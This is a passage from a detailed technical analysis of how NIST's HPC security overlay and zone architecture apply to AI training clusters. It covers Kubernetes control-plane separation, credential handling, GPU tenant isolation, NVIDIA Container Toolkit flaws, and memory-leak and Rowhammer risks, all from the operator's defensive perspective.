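That arrangement would slow researchers down. Thiergart and colleagues put training, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) inside the enclave. Much of that research consists of writing a few lines of code, checking the result and revising. An engineer who found a bug halfway through a training run would also have to test and sign the fix before restarting.

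A company could adopt part of the idea without preparing for the strongest attackers. Researchers may change their experiments every hour, but a large training run uses one image for weeks, so the company could require a second engineer to approve and sign that image. NIST abandoned the approved list because it would change too often. That reason applies much more to experiments than to a large run, but the overlay doesn't distinguish between the two because both belong to the computing zone.

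### Scanning less and patching later

For SI-3, which concerns malicious code, NIST considers it most effective to scan processes as they run. Periodically scanning a large file system is often infeasible and slows storage, and several nodes may scan the same shared files. NIST also expects the computers from which people connect to have malware protection, so that data is scanned before it reaches the HPC system.

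A company can enforce that on its employees' laptops, but most of what enters a training cluster never passes through one. The cluster fetches container images from a registry, and the training text may come straight from the web into object storage. Lee describes a compromised container image running on federal HPC machines as a threat that deserves national attention. The company would do better to check images in the registry than to depend on laptops.

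RA-5 covers scanning for known vulnerabilities, and NIST's advice on it fits AI clusters well. Where nodes are identical, scanning one may be enough, and where diskless nodes all load the same image, operators can scan one copy of the image. The same approach works for 1,024 pods that start from one container image. Scanning this way finds flaws that all the nodes share, but it won't find one node that an intruder has altered. To detect that, operators need another check, such as comparing what each node is running with what it should be running.

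Long jobs make it hard to patch on time. Under SI-2, organizations set deadlines for correcting flaws, but a job in the computing or data storage zone may run past them. NIST says only that this needs special handling. Operators may also have to wait for the hardware vendor or for third parties whose software theirs depends on.

On a shared supercomputer, administrators can patch nodes a few at a time as jobs finish. NIST suggests they can run these rolling upgrades through the scheduler like any other job. But a single run that occupies the whole cluster leaves no nodes free to patch. If all 1,024 nodes have to work together, taking one away for an upgrade stops the rest.

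But hardware failures already interrupt such runs. Engineers could keep patched spare nodes ready and swap them in when others fail. They could also plan a short stop to patch everything at once. NIST accepts interruptions elsewhere in the draft, noting in its discussion of emergency power that a job cut off by a power failure can restart and still produce correct results.

Patching in the middle of a run has its own risks. A new driver can slow communication between GPUs or slightly change the results, so a company may reasonably test it before installing it on thousands of machines. That justifies a delay of days for most flaws, but not leaving a serious, widely known flaw in place until a run of several months is over.

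### What NIST left unchanged

Five of the draft's eighteen control families have no HPC notes: incident response, media protection, personnel security, acquisition of systems and services, and supply chain risk management. SC-7, which covers protection of a system's boundaries, has none either, nor do its five enhancements in the baseline. These controls still apply in full, but operators get no advice on applying them to an HPC system.

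The gap in SC-7 is surprising because NIST's architecture consists of zones with boundaries between them. Some relevant advice appears under other controls. Under AC-4, NIST recommends sending users' outside connections through the access zone and inspecting a copy of the traffic where inspection would slow a large transfer. Under CA-9, it treats all four zones as a single component and refers readers to SP 800-223, a conceptual guide, for the connections between them. An operator who wants to know which traffic to block between two zones must work it out from that guide.

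Incident response on a supercomputer also differs from incident response on office systems. SP 800-223 warns that forensic copying may be infeasible at this scale. An AI company that found an intruder in the sixth week of a training run would have to decide whether to stop thousands of GPUs to preserve evidence, and whether it could still trust the latest checkpoint. Lee's slides list HPC-specific response plans among the measures operators should prepare in advance. Suggestions for securing the supply chain included detailed lists of each program's components, private copies of software repositories, and multi-factor authentication for people who publish packages.

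NIST acknowledges that a system with several tenants may need its own overlay, which operators can develop from this one. Yet SP 800-223 names tenants sharing the same nodes as the major threat in the computing zone, so the overlay offers the least help where the threat is greatest. This gap matters little to a company that has a whole cluster to itself, but a cloud provider renting parts of one cluster to competing AI companies would need much more. Participants in the 2025 exchange reported growing interest in sharing machines because systems had become so expensive, but they preferred to share only among tenants working at the same level of sensitivity.

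### Legal force and adoption

NIST wrote the overlay under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which makes the agency responsible for minimum security requirements for federal information systems. NIST's standards don't cover national security systems, which include classified ones, unless the officials in charge of those systems approve. The overlay also can't override standards that the Secretary of Commerce has made binding. Federal operators can adapt the overlay further, and many of its notes describe what they "may" do or should consider.

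The overlay is voluntary for private companies. An AI developer that ignored it while training a commercial model on its own cluster would not break any NIST rule, although a customer or a government contract could require the developer to follow it.

Operators have had more time to adopt the zones than the overlay. On the working group's website, Guo and colleagues give two examples of adoption, both concerning the architecture rather than the overlay. Amazon Web Services advises customers on building systems that follow SP 800-223, and Isambard-AI has followed that publication's recommendations. The Isambard-AI team in Bristol was using the zones in 2024, before NIST had published a draft of the overlay.

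The best evidence of federal practice comes from the third HPC Security Technical Exchange, held in September 2025. About 60 people from about 15 organizations attended, according to Lee. Lee reports that operators were arranging their systems around the SP 800-223 zones and that multi-tenancy was moving from theory to trials. Officials who approve federal systems for use had begun to deal with HPC's particular needs, and one slide includes the line "HPC is no longer out of scope." The slides don't include the number of sites using the zones, and the final overlay was still more than seven months away.

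NIST extended the comment deadline for the draft overlay by a month, to 4 August 2025. In November, a supercomputing conference held a panel on the draft, *NIST 800-234*, with speakers from NIST, ShorePoint, the University of Florida and Amazon Web Services. Idaho National Laboratory's *2026 HPC Security Technical Exchange Registration Form* announced a fourth meeting for 30 March to 2 April 2026, also before the final version came out.

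In June 2026, a month after the overlay's publication, Lee wrote that guidance still lagged behind the largest AI workloads. Lee's article concerns the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers with commercial clouds and outside partners. Lee argues that these connections end the isolation that had made weaker controls acceptable, and calls for controls based on the workload and the attackers' aims. Lee's employer has a commercial interest in the subject, but the criticism carries some weight because Lee helped write the overlay.

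According to Lee's slides, federal operators had also asked vendors for Kubernetes security configuration guides tuned for HPC. The draft overlay doesn't mention Kubernetes or containers.

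## Do the access and management zones stay separate when users work through cloud and Kubernetes APIs?

The researcher in the earlier example started a run on 8,192 GPUs by sending one request from a laptop to the Kubernetes API server. An administrator who wanted to stop that run, or let a new colleague see every job in the cluster, would send a request to the same address, so only permissions separate the administrator's access from the researcher's. On a supercomputer built to NIST's design, the administrator would instead go through a bastion host or a VPN to a network that researchers can't use.

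### Where the control components belong

The table assigns the example cluster's control components to zones, based on the functions Guo and colleagues give each zone. Most of the components have functions in two zones.

| Component | Function in the example cluster | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes API server | Checks callers' identities; accepts jobs and changes to the cluster | Access and management |
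| etcd, scheduler and controllers | Store the cluster's state and act on it | Management |
| Cloud console and APIs | Create and delete machines, networks, disks and whole clusters | Management, but open to the internet like the access zone |
| Identity service | Signs people in and issues credentials | Access (sign-in) and management (accounts and permissions) |
| Notebook server | Lets researchers run code from a browser | Access (the web page) and computing (the code) |
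| Build pipeline | Turns source code into container images | Computing; also management if it can deploy to the cluster |
| Image registry | Supplies the images that pods start from | Management, but with uploads from researchers |
| Bastion host | Admits administrators | Management, facing the access zone |

The database, scheduler and controllers are the easiest to place, because users never need to contact them directly. The registry is harder to place. Guo and colleagues put node images and version-controlled repositories in the management zone, where administrators maintain them, but in the example researchers build the training image and upload it themselves. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a service on Isambard-AI that keeps its store of approved images on the access side instead.

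Guo and colleagues note that automated building and testing has become common on HPC systems, but they don't assign it to a zone. A build pipeline runs code that any researcher may have changed, downloads packages from the internet, and often holds a credential that can deploy software to the cluster. A researcher who can edit the pipeline's script can use that credential without having been given it.

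Some cloud designs merge zones that NIST separates. One Oracle diagram of a GPU cluster puts the bastion host and the head node, which controls the cluster, on a single machine in the public part of the network. The fast RDMA network also links this machine to every compute node. An intruder who took it over could control access to the cluster, manage it and reach the GPUs directly.

Traditional supercomputers also have machines that span zones. *ExaFEL*, an article on analyzing X-ray laser data on supercomputers while an experiment is still running, describes programs that must run unattended for days while connected to both outside hosts and the center's file systems. Programs that choose the next job also need access to a scheduler such as Slurm. These programs often run on login nodes and data transfer nodes. Slurm's controller, which runs on a management node, can also take web requests,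 as *A Kubernetes 'Bridge' operator between cloud and external resources* (2022) explains. The problem therefore predates Kubernetes, but it affects a few machines on a supercomputer rather than the main way users reach the system, as it does on the example cluster.

### A management service that every researcher calls

SP 800-223 contains the same tension. Guo and colleagues put schedulers, including Kubernetes, in the management zone and write that ordinary users don't need to reach that zone's servers or services "in a direct way," but they also let those users reach the scheduler through commands or an API.

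With Slurm, these statements are fairly easy to reconcile. Researchers send commands to the controller from a login node inside the system's perimeter. Administrators send commands to the same controller, which distinguishes the two groups by their accounts, so the separation partly depends on permissions even with Slurm. But the controller mainly manages jobs, queues and node availability, while the Kubernetes API can also change network rules, stored passwords, other people's permissions and the system software on every node. A mistake in a researcher's permissions can therefore do much more damage with Kubernetes.

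Guo and colleagues warn that operators must isolate and secure the APIs of container orchestration tools, but they don't explain how to isolate an API that every researcher has to call. Guo and Tomlinson add that attackers could exploit orchestration APIs to intercept training data or manipulate model weights, but they describe the management zone of an AI data center as operating much like an HPC cluster's.

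### Testing AC-2, AC-3 and AC-17(4)

Under AC-2, NIST makes the management zone accessible only to system administrators. Taken literally, this rule prohibits the researcher's request to the API server. NIST restricts the data storage zone in the same words but explains that users may reach their data through APIs, such as a mounted file system, as long as they can't log in to the storage servers. It adds no such explanation for the management zone. NIST probably didn't mean to forbid job submission, since SP 800-223 allows it. If the storage exception also applied to the management zone, the example cluster would comply, because researchers call the API server but can't log in to the machine it runs on.

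However, a ban on logging in protects a storage server much better than it protects a Kubernetes API server. A file system's interface lets users read and write files, and even a user with excessive rights can't use it to reconfigure the storage servers. In Kubernetes, a user with excessive rights can reconfigure the whole cluster through the API, without logging in to any server.

Under NIST's guidance for AC-3, which covers what users can do once they have access, privileges granted in one zone "may not be automatically cascaded" to another. That wording could be a prohibition or just a caution. Kubernetes starts well, because its standard permission system gives a new user no rights over jobs until an administrator grants them. But a user who can create pods in a namespace can run them under any of that namespace's service accounts, which are identities for programs, and have them read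 the passwords stored there. If an administrator has put a service account with rights to manage the cluster in the researchers' namespace, anyone who can run a job there can also manage the cluster. A pod that mounts its node's file system may give its owner control of that node.

The example cluster fails AC-17(4). NIST wants administrators to reach the management zone by an approved path, such as a gateway or bastion host, that doesn't overlap with the paths users take. For example, it suggests separate networks, or virtual networks on shared switches, for login access and API access to the zone. NIST therefore expected some API calls to enter the management zone, though the draft overlay doesn't specify who would make them. On the example cluster, researchers' and administrators' requests travel over the same network to the same program, so their paths aren't separate under any reading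 of the control.

In NIST's design, a thief with an administrator's password still has to get onto the administrators' network. When administrators and researchers use the same Kubernetes API, a stolen administrator credential, often a small file on a laptop, works from anywhere the researchers' credentials work. Every researcher can also send requests to the program that controls the cluster, so any of them could try to exploit a flaw in its code. A badly written script that sends thousands of requests could slow it for everyone, although Kubernetes can reserve capacity for administrators.

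### When a cloud provider runs the control plane

Many companies don't run the API server themselves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell managed Kubernetes services, in which the provider's staff install, patch and back up the control plane. The customer's engineers can't log in to its servers or open its database directly, so they administer the cluster entirely through the API.

This changes who counts as an administrator under AC-2. The people with full control of the management servers work for the provider, and the customer can't see their names or approve their accounts. The customer's own administrators have high privileges but no separate machine to use them on. A bastion host can still control access to the API, but the customer's administrators have no management server to log in to behind it.

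In 2025, all three companies' services gave the API server of a standard new cluster a public internet address unless the customer chose otherwise. Callers needed valid credentials, but anyone could send requests to the server, and a stolen credential worked from any country. Customers could limit the permitted source addresses or make the server reachable only from a private network. These defaults can change, so an operator needs to check the setting on each cluster. In its guide to moving HPC systems to Azure, Microsoft describes private addresses as common practice in production and recommends reaching them through its bastion service or a VPN gateway.

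The customer's logs also have gaps. Kubernetes can record who made each API request and what it concerned. In 2025, customers of Amazon's and Microsoft's Kubernetes services had to turn on delivery of these records, while Google's service recorded changes by default but not most reads. An operator who kept the defaults might therefore have no record that someone had read a stored password. Even with all logging turned on, the customer has no record of what happens on the control plane's own servers. The customer therefore gets only part of the logs for the management zone, where NIST wants the most detailed logging.

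An attacker can also bypass Kubernetes by using the cloud provider's own APIs, which are on the public internet because customers need them before they have any network in the cloud. A thief who copies an engineer's cloud credential from a laptop can call those APIs from anywhere, with all the engineer's rights over disks and node images. Some services also link cloud and Kubernetes permissions. On Amazon's service, for example, the cloud identity that creates a cluster becomes a Kubernetes administrator by default. The thief never touches a login node or a bastion host, so the access zone has nothing to block or record. The theft would show only in the cloud account's audit log.

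Making the API server private doesn't close this route. On some services, someone with the same cloud credential can make the server public again. The customer can write a policy that rejects cloud requests from unfamiliar networks or from people who haven't used multi-factor authentication. For an administrator's credential, that policy does most of what the access zone does on a supercomputer.

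### Are the zones functions or places?

One could defend the model by reading NIST's zones as functions rather than machines. Guo and colleagues call them "function zones" and allow the management zone to consist of cloud services. On this reading, the same API server performs an access function when it checks who is calling and a management function when it changes the cluster. Guo and Tomlinson similarly allow AI gateways to belong to the access zone or the computing zone, depending on the application.

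The reply is right that the model is still useful when a component belongs to two zones, and that asking which functions the component combines is a good way to find risks. But NIST's security advice also depends on where components sit in the network. AC-17(4) concerns access paths, and the management networks protect the management zone because outside machines can't reach them. On a supercomputer, an attacker usually needs both a route into the management network and the right permissions. When one API server handles both access and management for everyone, an attacker may need only one wrongly granted permission.

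So an operator who adopts the functional view needs another safeguard to replace the missing network barrier. A second check that uses the same credential adds little, because anyone who steals the credential can pass both checks.

### Rebuilding the boundary

The simplest measure is to give the API server a private address. Anyone outside the private network must then connect through a VPN or a bastion host before sending a request, which restores the access zone. This doesn't separate researchers from administrators, because both reach the server by the same private route.

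Separate accounts help keep the access and management zones apart. Under AC-6(5), NIST recommends that administrators have ordinary accounts for ordinary work and don't run users' jobs with full privileges. A company could give engineers everyday credentials that can only submit jobs, and a separate administrative role that lasts an hour, requires a hardware key, and works only from the bastion host's network. Users and administrators would still call the same API server, but an administrator's credential stolen from a laptop would fail when used from that laptop. This comes close to the purpose of AC-17(4), though every researcher could still reach a flaw in the API server itself.

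Admission rules limit what researchers can do with the permissions they have. After the API server confirms that a caller may create an object, these rules can reject or alter the object before the server stores it. A common rule rejects pods that request administrator powers on their node. On Isambard-AI, Watson and colleagues use a rule that alters objects. When someone creates a group of pods for Ray, a program that spreads AI work over several nodes, the rule adds the label that gives the group its own isolated part of the fast network. If the rule fails to run, the server rejects the request.

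Isambard-AI also shows where admission rules are hard to apply. Jobs that use its fast network need devices and software libraries from the node itself, so the team runs them in a namespace that permits privileged pods. Watson and colleagues write that this gives attackers a broad target and undermines the cluster's isolation. They propose more selective admission rules. Training jobs need the fast network, so an AI company that copied this setup would apply its weakest rules to its most valuable work. How a program gets from such a pod to the rest of the node concerns the computing zone.

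Operators can also keep researchers away from the powerful API. FRIDGE, an Isambard-AI service, is for researchers who analyze sensitive data such as medical records. Their home institution has two internal networks, one for the operators who configure the service and one for the researchers who submit jobs, each with its own API. The supercomputer has two Kubernetes clusters. The access cluster receives requests, and a proxy there passes jobs to the isolated cluster, which does the computing and has no direct public connection. A separate FRIDGE API in the isolated cluster accepts the jobs and starts them from templates the operators have prepared.

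This is much closer to NIST's design than a single shared API server. Researchers get a narrow service for submitting work, and operators connect from a different network. The separation is incomplete because the home institution's two networks share one public address for outgoing traffic. The team also ran the control plane on the same nodes as the jobs. By default, a networking program then blocked access to the Kubernetes API from outside those nodes, until the team changed the settings by hand. Watson and colleagues suggest moving the control plane off the fast network.

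Templates suit a hospital researcher who runs a known kind of analysis. An AI researcher who changes the structure of a job every day would find them restrictive and would probably ask for exceptions. Templates fit a large training run better, because its job description hardly changes for weeks.

Giving each tenant a separate cluster limits the damage from mistakes. Each cluster has its own API server and database, so a researcher who accidentally gains administrator rights can't use them on another tenant's work. A company with no outside tenants could similarly keep its main training run on one cluster and experiments on another. This requires an additional control plane to run or rent, and GPUs can't move between clusters as freely. Somebody with enough rights in a cloud account can still change every cluster in it, so the main run would need its own account as well.

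A company can restore most of NIST's boundary by using private addresses, separate administrator roles, and a separate account and cluster for the main run. Even carefully written Kubernetes permissions don't provide it on their own.

### Running Slurm and Kubernetes together

Many operators use both Slurm and Kubernetes, and how they combine them determines who must call the Kubernetes API. SchedMD describes Slurm as better for work that runs for a limited time on many nodes under strict rules, and Kubernetes as better for work that runs indefinitely on one node and can grow with demand. A training run resembles the first kind, while a notebook server or a trained model answering requests resembles the second.

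The most cautious arrangement is to run Kubernetes and Slurm side by side. *Kubernetes in HPC Environments*, a guide from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes an experiment in which Kubernetes automates the building and testing of software while Slurm continues to run users' jobs. Researchers have no reason to call the Kubernetes API, so the existing boundary between the zones stays in place. Isambard-AI goes further by providing Kubernetes to users who need it. Administrators reserve a group of nodes in Slurm so that no ordinary job can run on them, then install Kubernetes on those nodes. Watson and colleagues still expect Slurm to schedule the largest jobs.

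Kubernetes slows small messages on this hardware. Watson and colleagues found that a small message took about 2.22 microseconds to travel between two nodes on the bare machine and 3.11 in Kubernetes, with or without isolation between tenants on the fast network. Peak bandwidth was 200 gigabits per second in every case, so jobs that send large messages should lose little speed. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) introduces a way to isolate tenants on the same type of network and also reports no systematic loss of network speed. With isolation, jobs took about 3.5 percent longer to start when their number rose and fell gradually, and 1.6 percent longer when they arrived in a burst. These delays are too small to justify leaving tenants unseparated.

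Other operators run Slurm on top of Kubernetes. NVIDIA does this in production on clusters with more than 1,000 GPU nodes and 8,000 GPUs, about the size of the example cluster. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, describes a similar product in *Introducing SUNK*. Researchers connect to login nodes and see what looks like a normal Slurm cluster, while Slurm's node program runs in a pod on each machine.

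Running Slurm inside Kubernetes separates the zones better than letting everyone call Kubernetes. Researchers reach Slurm through login nodes, and only administrators need the Kubernetes API, which can then be on its own network. This makes AC-17(4) achievable again. But CoreWeave keeps Slurm's settings, startup scripts and database passwords as Kubernetes objects, so whoever controls Kubernetes also controls Slurm. *Survey of adaptive containerization architectures for HPC* (2023) also notes that a scheduler inside Kubernetes needs privileged and possibly exclusive access to the hardware. It advises operators to take great care before putting different tenants' pods on the same nodes or giving customers elevated rights.

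The reverse is to put Kubernetes on top of Slurm. *Running Cloud-native Workloads on HPC with High-Performance Kubernetes* (2024) describes a design in which a user sends a standard request to a Kubernetes API and a translator turns it into a Slurm script. The job then enters Slurm's queue like any other, so researchers get the interface they want while Slurm still controls what runs where. If the Kubernetes part runs under an ordinary user's account, an intruder who takes it over gains only that user's right to submit jobs. The approach doesn't yet suit AI training. *Security Analysis of Ephemeral Kubernetes in HPC Environments* (Madde, 2026), a student report from the University of Göttingen, lists missing GPU support among its limits.

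Madde also describes a tool that starts a whole Kubernetes cluster inside a Slurm job. The first version worked on only one node and had slow networking. The second reaches near bare-metal speeds but needs a newer Linux kernel than some HPC sites have.

NVIDIA mentions another combination, slurm-bridge, in which Slurm chooses the nodes for Kubernetes pods. It improves scheduling, but users submit the pods through Kubernetes, so operators still have to decide who may call the API server.

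Giving each tenant a separate cluster could be easier if the clusters are temporary. *The Flux Operator* describes software that creates small batch clusters inside Kubernetes, each with its own Flux scheduler. In 20 repetitions at each size from 8 to 64 nodes on Amazon's cloud, every cluster was ready in under a minute. These clusters all depend on the underlying Kubernetes control plane, so they separate tenants' queues but not the administration of the Kubernetes cluster.

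*Ephemeral Kubernetes*, a 2025 proof of concept from GWDG, the University of Göttingen's computing center, creates complete, separate Kubernetes clusters almost as quickly. It reboots HPC nodes into system images that contain Kubernetes and sets up a cluster in less than 90 seconds. The control plane needs at least three nodes. When the tenant has finished, another reboot returns the nodes to their previous use.

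Madde found that this speed depended on a dangerous shortcut, in which the node that starts the cluster creates a file with full administrator credentials and copies it to a folder that every node mounts. Other nodes, including those that only run jobs, use the file to join. An intruder on any node, or in a container that can read the folder, can use the file to start a privileged container on a different node and replace that node's administrator password. The operator can't revoke the stolen credentials without rebuilding the cluster.

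This is the cascade that AC-3 addresses, in which access to one compute node becomes control of the management zone. A separate cluster for each tenant isn't enough if the administrator's credentials are stored where the jobs run. Madde proposes two alternatives. In the first, each node receives its own key, downloads the credentials from a protected server and deletes the key after joining. That removes the file from the shared folder, but every node still handles administrator credentials. The second gives nodes limited tokens that let them join the cluster and perform a few specific tasks. This follows NIST's principle more closely, because a node that only runs jobs never needs an administrator's rights.

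## Does the computing zone keep jobs and tenants apart on shared GPUs?

An intruder who takes over one node of the example cluster controls eight GPUs and a connection to the fast network. How much more they can reach depends on who else uses the node and on what separates it from the other 1,023 nodes. Even a company with the whole cluster to itself needs separation, to keep a careless experiment from interfering with its main training run.

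### What separates two jobs

User accounts are the oldest way to separate jobs. On a traditional supercomputer, two researchers' programs can run on the same node under one kernel, and the kernel keeps each account out of the other's memory and private files. Guo and colleagues write that operating system enforcement and file permissions are often the only boundaries between users. A kernel flaw or a carelessly set permission can remove those boundaries.

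A container lets the operator limit what a program can see on the node and which kernel operations it can use, but all containers on the node share the same kernel. Privileged pods, such as those Isambard-AI permits for jobs on its fast network, lose most of this protection. They can use the node's devices and change its settings, so anyone who controls one effectively has administrator access to the node.

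A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an intruder who breaks out of a container inside one must also get past the hypervisor to reach the physical node. Kubernetes can run each pod in a small virtual machine and assign whole GPUs to that machine, although this adds software to maintain and can complicate access to the fast network.

None of these boundaries divides a GPU. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) explains that GPUs do not track who owns the data in their memory. The safest arrangement is therefore to give each GPU to one job at a time. Time-slicing lets several programs take turns on a GPU, but it does not reserve memory for each program or stop one program's crash from affecting the others. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides some server GPUs into as many as seven partitions, each with its own memory and processing units. Even these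 partitions may leak. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that challenged their isolation and found leaks through the links between GPUs.

A tenant with its own nodes may still share a network with everyone else. The operator can prevent this by dividing the network into partitions, so that switches and network cards drop any traffic between them. A partition that the switches enforce still works after an intruder takes control of a node, unlike a firewall in the node's kernel.

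### Three layouts of the example cluster

The table compares three ways of using the same 1,024 nodes. It assumes that an intruder has full control of one of them.

| Layout | Who shares the hardware | What the intruder could reach |
|---|---|---|
| One tenant | One company uses every node | About 31 gigabytes of weights in the node's GPUs; the whole model, if the node's credentials can read checkpoints; the other nodes, over the fast network |
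| Whole nodes per tenant | For example, eight tenants with 128 nodes each | The same things within one tenant's share; other tenants, if the network has no partitions or the node holds credentials for the whole cluster |
| Fractional GPUs | Up to 56 tenants on one node, with seven partitions on each GPU | The jobs and credentials of every tenant on the node, and everything those credentials open |

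In the earlier example, 64 nodes hold one copy of a two-terabyte model, so each node holds about 31 gigabytes. That is too little to run the model, but the pods also hold credentials for reading checkpoints. If the pods share one identity that can read every piece, an intruder on any node can copy the whole model.

Having no other tenants therefore does little to protect the company from theft. The company can set its own boundaries by giving the main training run separate nodes and a separate network partition, and by keeping notebooks and experiments elsewhere.

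Assigning whole nodes to each tenant suits a provider that rents to several AI companies. NIST's rule that users may enter only their assigned nodes takes extra work to enforce in Kubernetes, which puts a pod on any node with room for it unless the operator reserves nodes for each tenant. Reserving nodes keeps one tenant's programs off another's hardware while both are running. The tenants still share the control plane, and each may find data left on a node by its previous user.

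Splitting a GPU among small jobs saves money. Guo and Tomlinson report that AI data centers may share accelerators this way to keep them busy, but warn that data could leak between tenants and that one tenant could slow another down. A large training run needs whole GPUs, so it gains nothing from sharing them. A company could reserve a few nodes for researchers who each need only part of a GPU, and give those nodes no credentials for the main run's checkpoints.

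### When root on one node means root everywhere

Root is the Linux administrator account, and ordinary file permissions don't restrict it. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on the configuration, root on one compute node may be equivalent to root on every system in the HPC zones.

The danger arises because the machines trust one another. The servers of a parallel file system usually trust each node to enforce file permissions, so an intruder with root on a node can pose as any user. According to Guo and colleagues, a rogue machine that can mount the file system would control all of its data. It could also forge packets on the fast network and might gain privileges in other zones. Many Slurm clusters also keep the same secret key on every node to authenticate requests, so an intruder can steal it from any one of them.

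Kubernetes avoids part of this problem. Each node's kubelet can have its own credential, and a standard setting limits that credential to the pods on its node and the passwords they use, so stealing it doesn't give an attacker access to the rest of the cluster.

The system pods that run on every node can be more dangerous. A GPU cluster typically has them for networking, storage, monitoring and making the GPUs available to jobs. Many are privileged, and some have service accounts with rights over the whole cluster, such as permission to read every stored password. Anyone with root on a node can use the credentials of any pod running there, so if a system pod has cluster-wide rights, root on any one of the 1,024 nodes is enough to use them.

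This is the Kubernetes version of the problem NIST warns about, and it also depends on configuration. Operators can limit each agent to the objects it needs on its own node. Components that need broad rights can run on a few management nodes that never run users' jobs. The temporary Kubernetes clusters in Göttingen were an extreme case of granting too much access, because they copied an administrator's credentials to a folder on every node.

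An operator can test for the problem by listing every credential on an ordinary compute node and checking what each one permits. If any of them lets an intruder create a pod on another node or read another tenant's passwords, a break-in on one node may spread to the whole cluster.

### Flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit

A container normally can't use a GPU because it doesn't have access to the node's GPU device files and driver libraries. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds them when the container starts. It does this with root privileges on the node while handling an image that a user may have built, so a bug in the toolkit can expose the whole node.

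NVIDIA fixed three serious flaws of this kind in less than a year. The first, CVE-2024-0132, was a timing flaw that could give a malicious image access to the node's file system. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.16.2 in September 2024, but researchers found a way around the fix. NVIDIA fixed this second flaw, CVE-2025-23359, in version 1.17.4 in February 2025. The third, CVE-2025-23266, was in a program the toolkit runs during startup, and it could let an image run its own code on the node as root. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 in July 2025.

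All three flaws let an intruder escape from a container to its host. If several tenants shared the node, the intruder could have reached all their jobs. If one tenant had the node to itself, the intruder would have gained that tenant's data and the credentials of the system pods. If each pod ran in its own virtual machine along with the toolkit, the intruder would have had root access only in that virtual machine.

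The flaws also strengthen the case for approving images before a large run. To exploit them, an attacker had to get the cluster to start a malicious image, so a rule that allowed only signed images would have stopped anyone who couldn't get one signed. The rule would have helped less on nodes used for experiments.

### Data left behind on a node

Guo and colleagues suggest several ways to clean compute nodes between jobs. Operators can check a node's health when a job ends, and remove or reboot it if it fails. They can also reset the GPUs, validate firmware, reboot after every job, and confirm that critical files are unchanged. Guo and colleagues add that operators must balance this work against keeping the machine busy. Rebooting after every job takes a tiny share of a node's time when jobs run for several weeks, but a large share when the node runs hundreds of short jobs a day.

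The overlay makes one part of this advice a requirement. SC-4, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-4*, requires organizations to prevent unintended transfers of information through shared system resources. For the computing zone, NIST adds that operators should ensure that a user's data is cleared from an accelerator before the accelerator goes to the next user.

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen, 2024) showed that on AMD, Apple and Qualcomm chips, a program could read what another program had left in local memory, a small and fast working area inside a GPU, even across a container boundary. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time a program ran on the GPU. When the card ran a language model with seven billion parameters, that added up to 181 megabytes per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision. Qualcomm released a firmware patch for some devices. These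 leaks were between programs on the same GPU, so giving each tenant whole GPUs reduces the exposure, as long as the operator clears them between tenants.

Resetting a GPU may not clear its memory. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) describes tests in which researchers wrote a known string to GPU memory, took some action, and then searched for the string. In one set, the data survived a GPU reset and a soft reboot if error-correcting code (ECC), which detects and repairs faulty bits, was off. With ECC on, the data disappeared, but only as a side effect. A hard reset, which cuts the power, always removed it. These GPUs are old and current ones may behave differently, but an operator can run the same test after its own clean-up procedure.

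Clearing the GPU also does not clear the node's main memory. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examined software for running language models on consumer machines. After a clean-up step in the software, prompts from 11 of 12 previous tenants were still recoverable. In another test, the model ran partly on a GPU, and a snapshot of main memory taken right after a request contained nine marked prompts. After two more requests, all sixteen marked prompts were recoverable. Reading another program's main memory generally requires high privileges, so the danger is mostly on nodes an intruder already controls. But SC-4's note for the computing zone mentions only accelerators, so an operator who followed it narrowly would miss this data.

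Clearing GPUs between jobs is less straightforward in Kubernetes than in Slurm. Slurm can run an administrator's script on each node when a job ends, which is a natural place to clear the GPUs. In Kubernetes, the software that manages a node's GPUs can reset them before a container starts, but this step is optional. The operator has to check whether the software uses it and whether the reset removes all leftover data.

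UpGuard's *SC-4* also notes that the control doesn't address covert channels, in which two programs exchange information through something not meant for communication, such as the timing of shared hardware. The overlay doesn't include SC-31, the catalogue's control on covert channels, and it has no HPC notes on SC-39, which concerns keeping processes apart. Yet SP 800-223 names side-channel attacks between tenants as a major threat. Whole-node scheduling protects against these attacks better than any amount of clearing, because tenants never use the same processor or GPU at the same time.

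### Rowhammer attacks on GPUs

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighboring rows change value. The program can then alter data it has no permission to write, and clearing memory between jobs doesn't prevent this.

The first results on NVIDIA GPUs were modest. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports eight bit flips across four memory banks on an A6000 workstation card, and none on an A100 server card or a laptop RTX 3080. The flips were still enough to reduce the accuracy of AI models by changing their weights. *GPUBreach* (2026) considers GPUs shared by Kubernetes containers and uses bit flips on an A6000 to gain higher privileges. Both attacks required ECC to be off, and NVIDIA recommended turning it on.

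By late 2026, that advice was no longer enough for some cards. Lin and colleagues tested four workstation models, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, on four memory banks each. With ECC off, they found about 73,000 to 378,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. They also found 387 double flips and two triple flips. The ECC on these cards can correct one wrong bit in a small block and detect two, but it may miss three.

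Lin and colleagues then turned ECC on for the A6000. The attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error made the GPU unusable until it was reset. They also gained root on the host, starting from an ordinary user's GPU program, so a tenant with part of one such GPU could threaten everyone on the node. The researchers could not test ECC on the other three models, because the cloud provider renting them out didn't let customers enable it.

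Most large training runs use server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while the affected cards use GDDR6. *GPUHammer* found no flips on an A100 with HBM, and Lin and colleagues found none on an A30. Both cards are from the 2020 Ampere generation, so the results are weak evidence about newer ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that the chips may have better defenses or that the attack may need refinement. For now, the main training run is at less risk than the notebooks and small experiments that a company might run on cheaper workstation GPUs.

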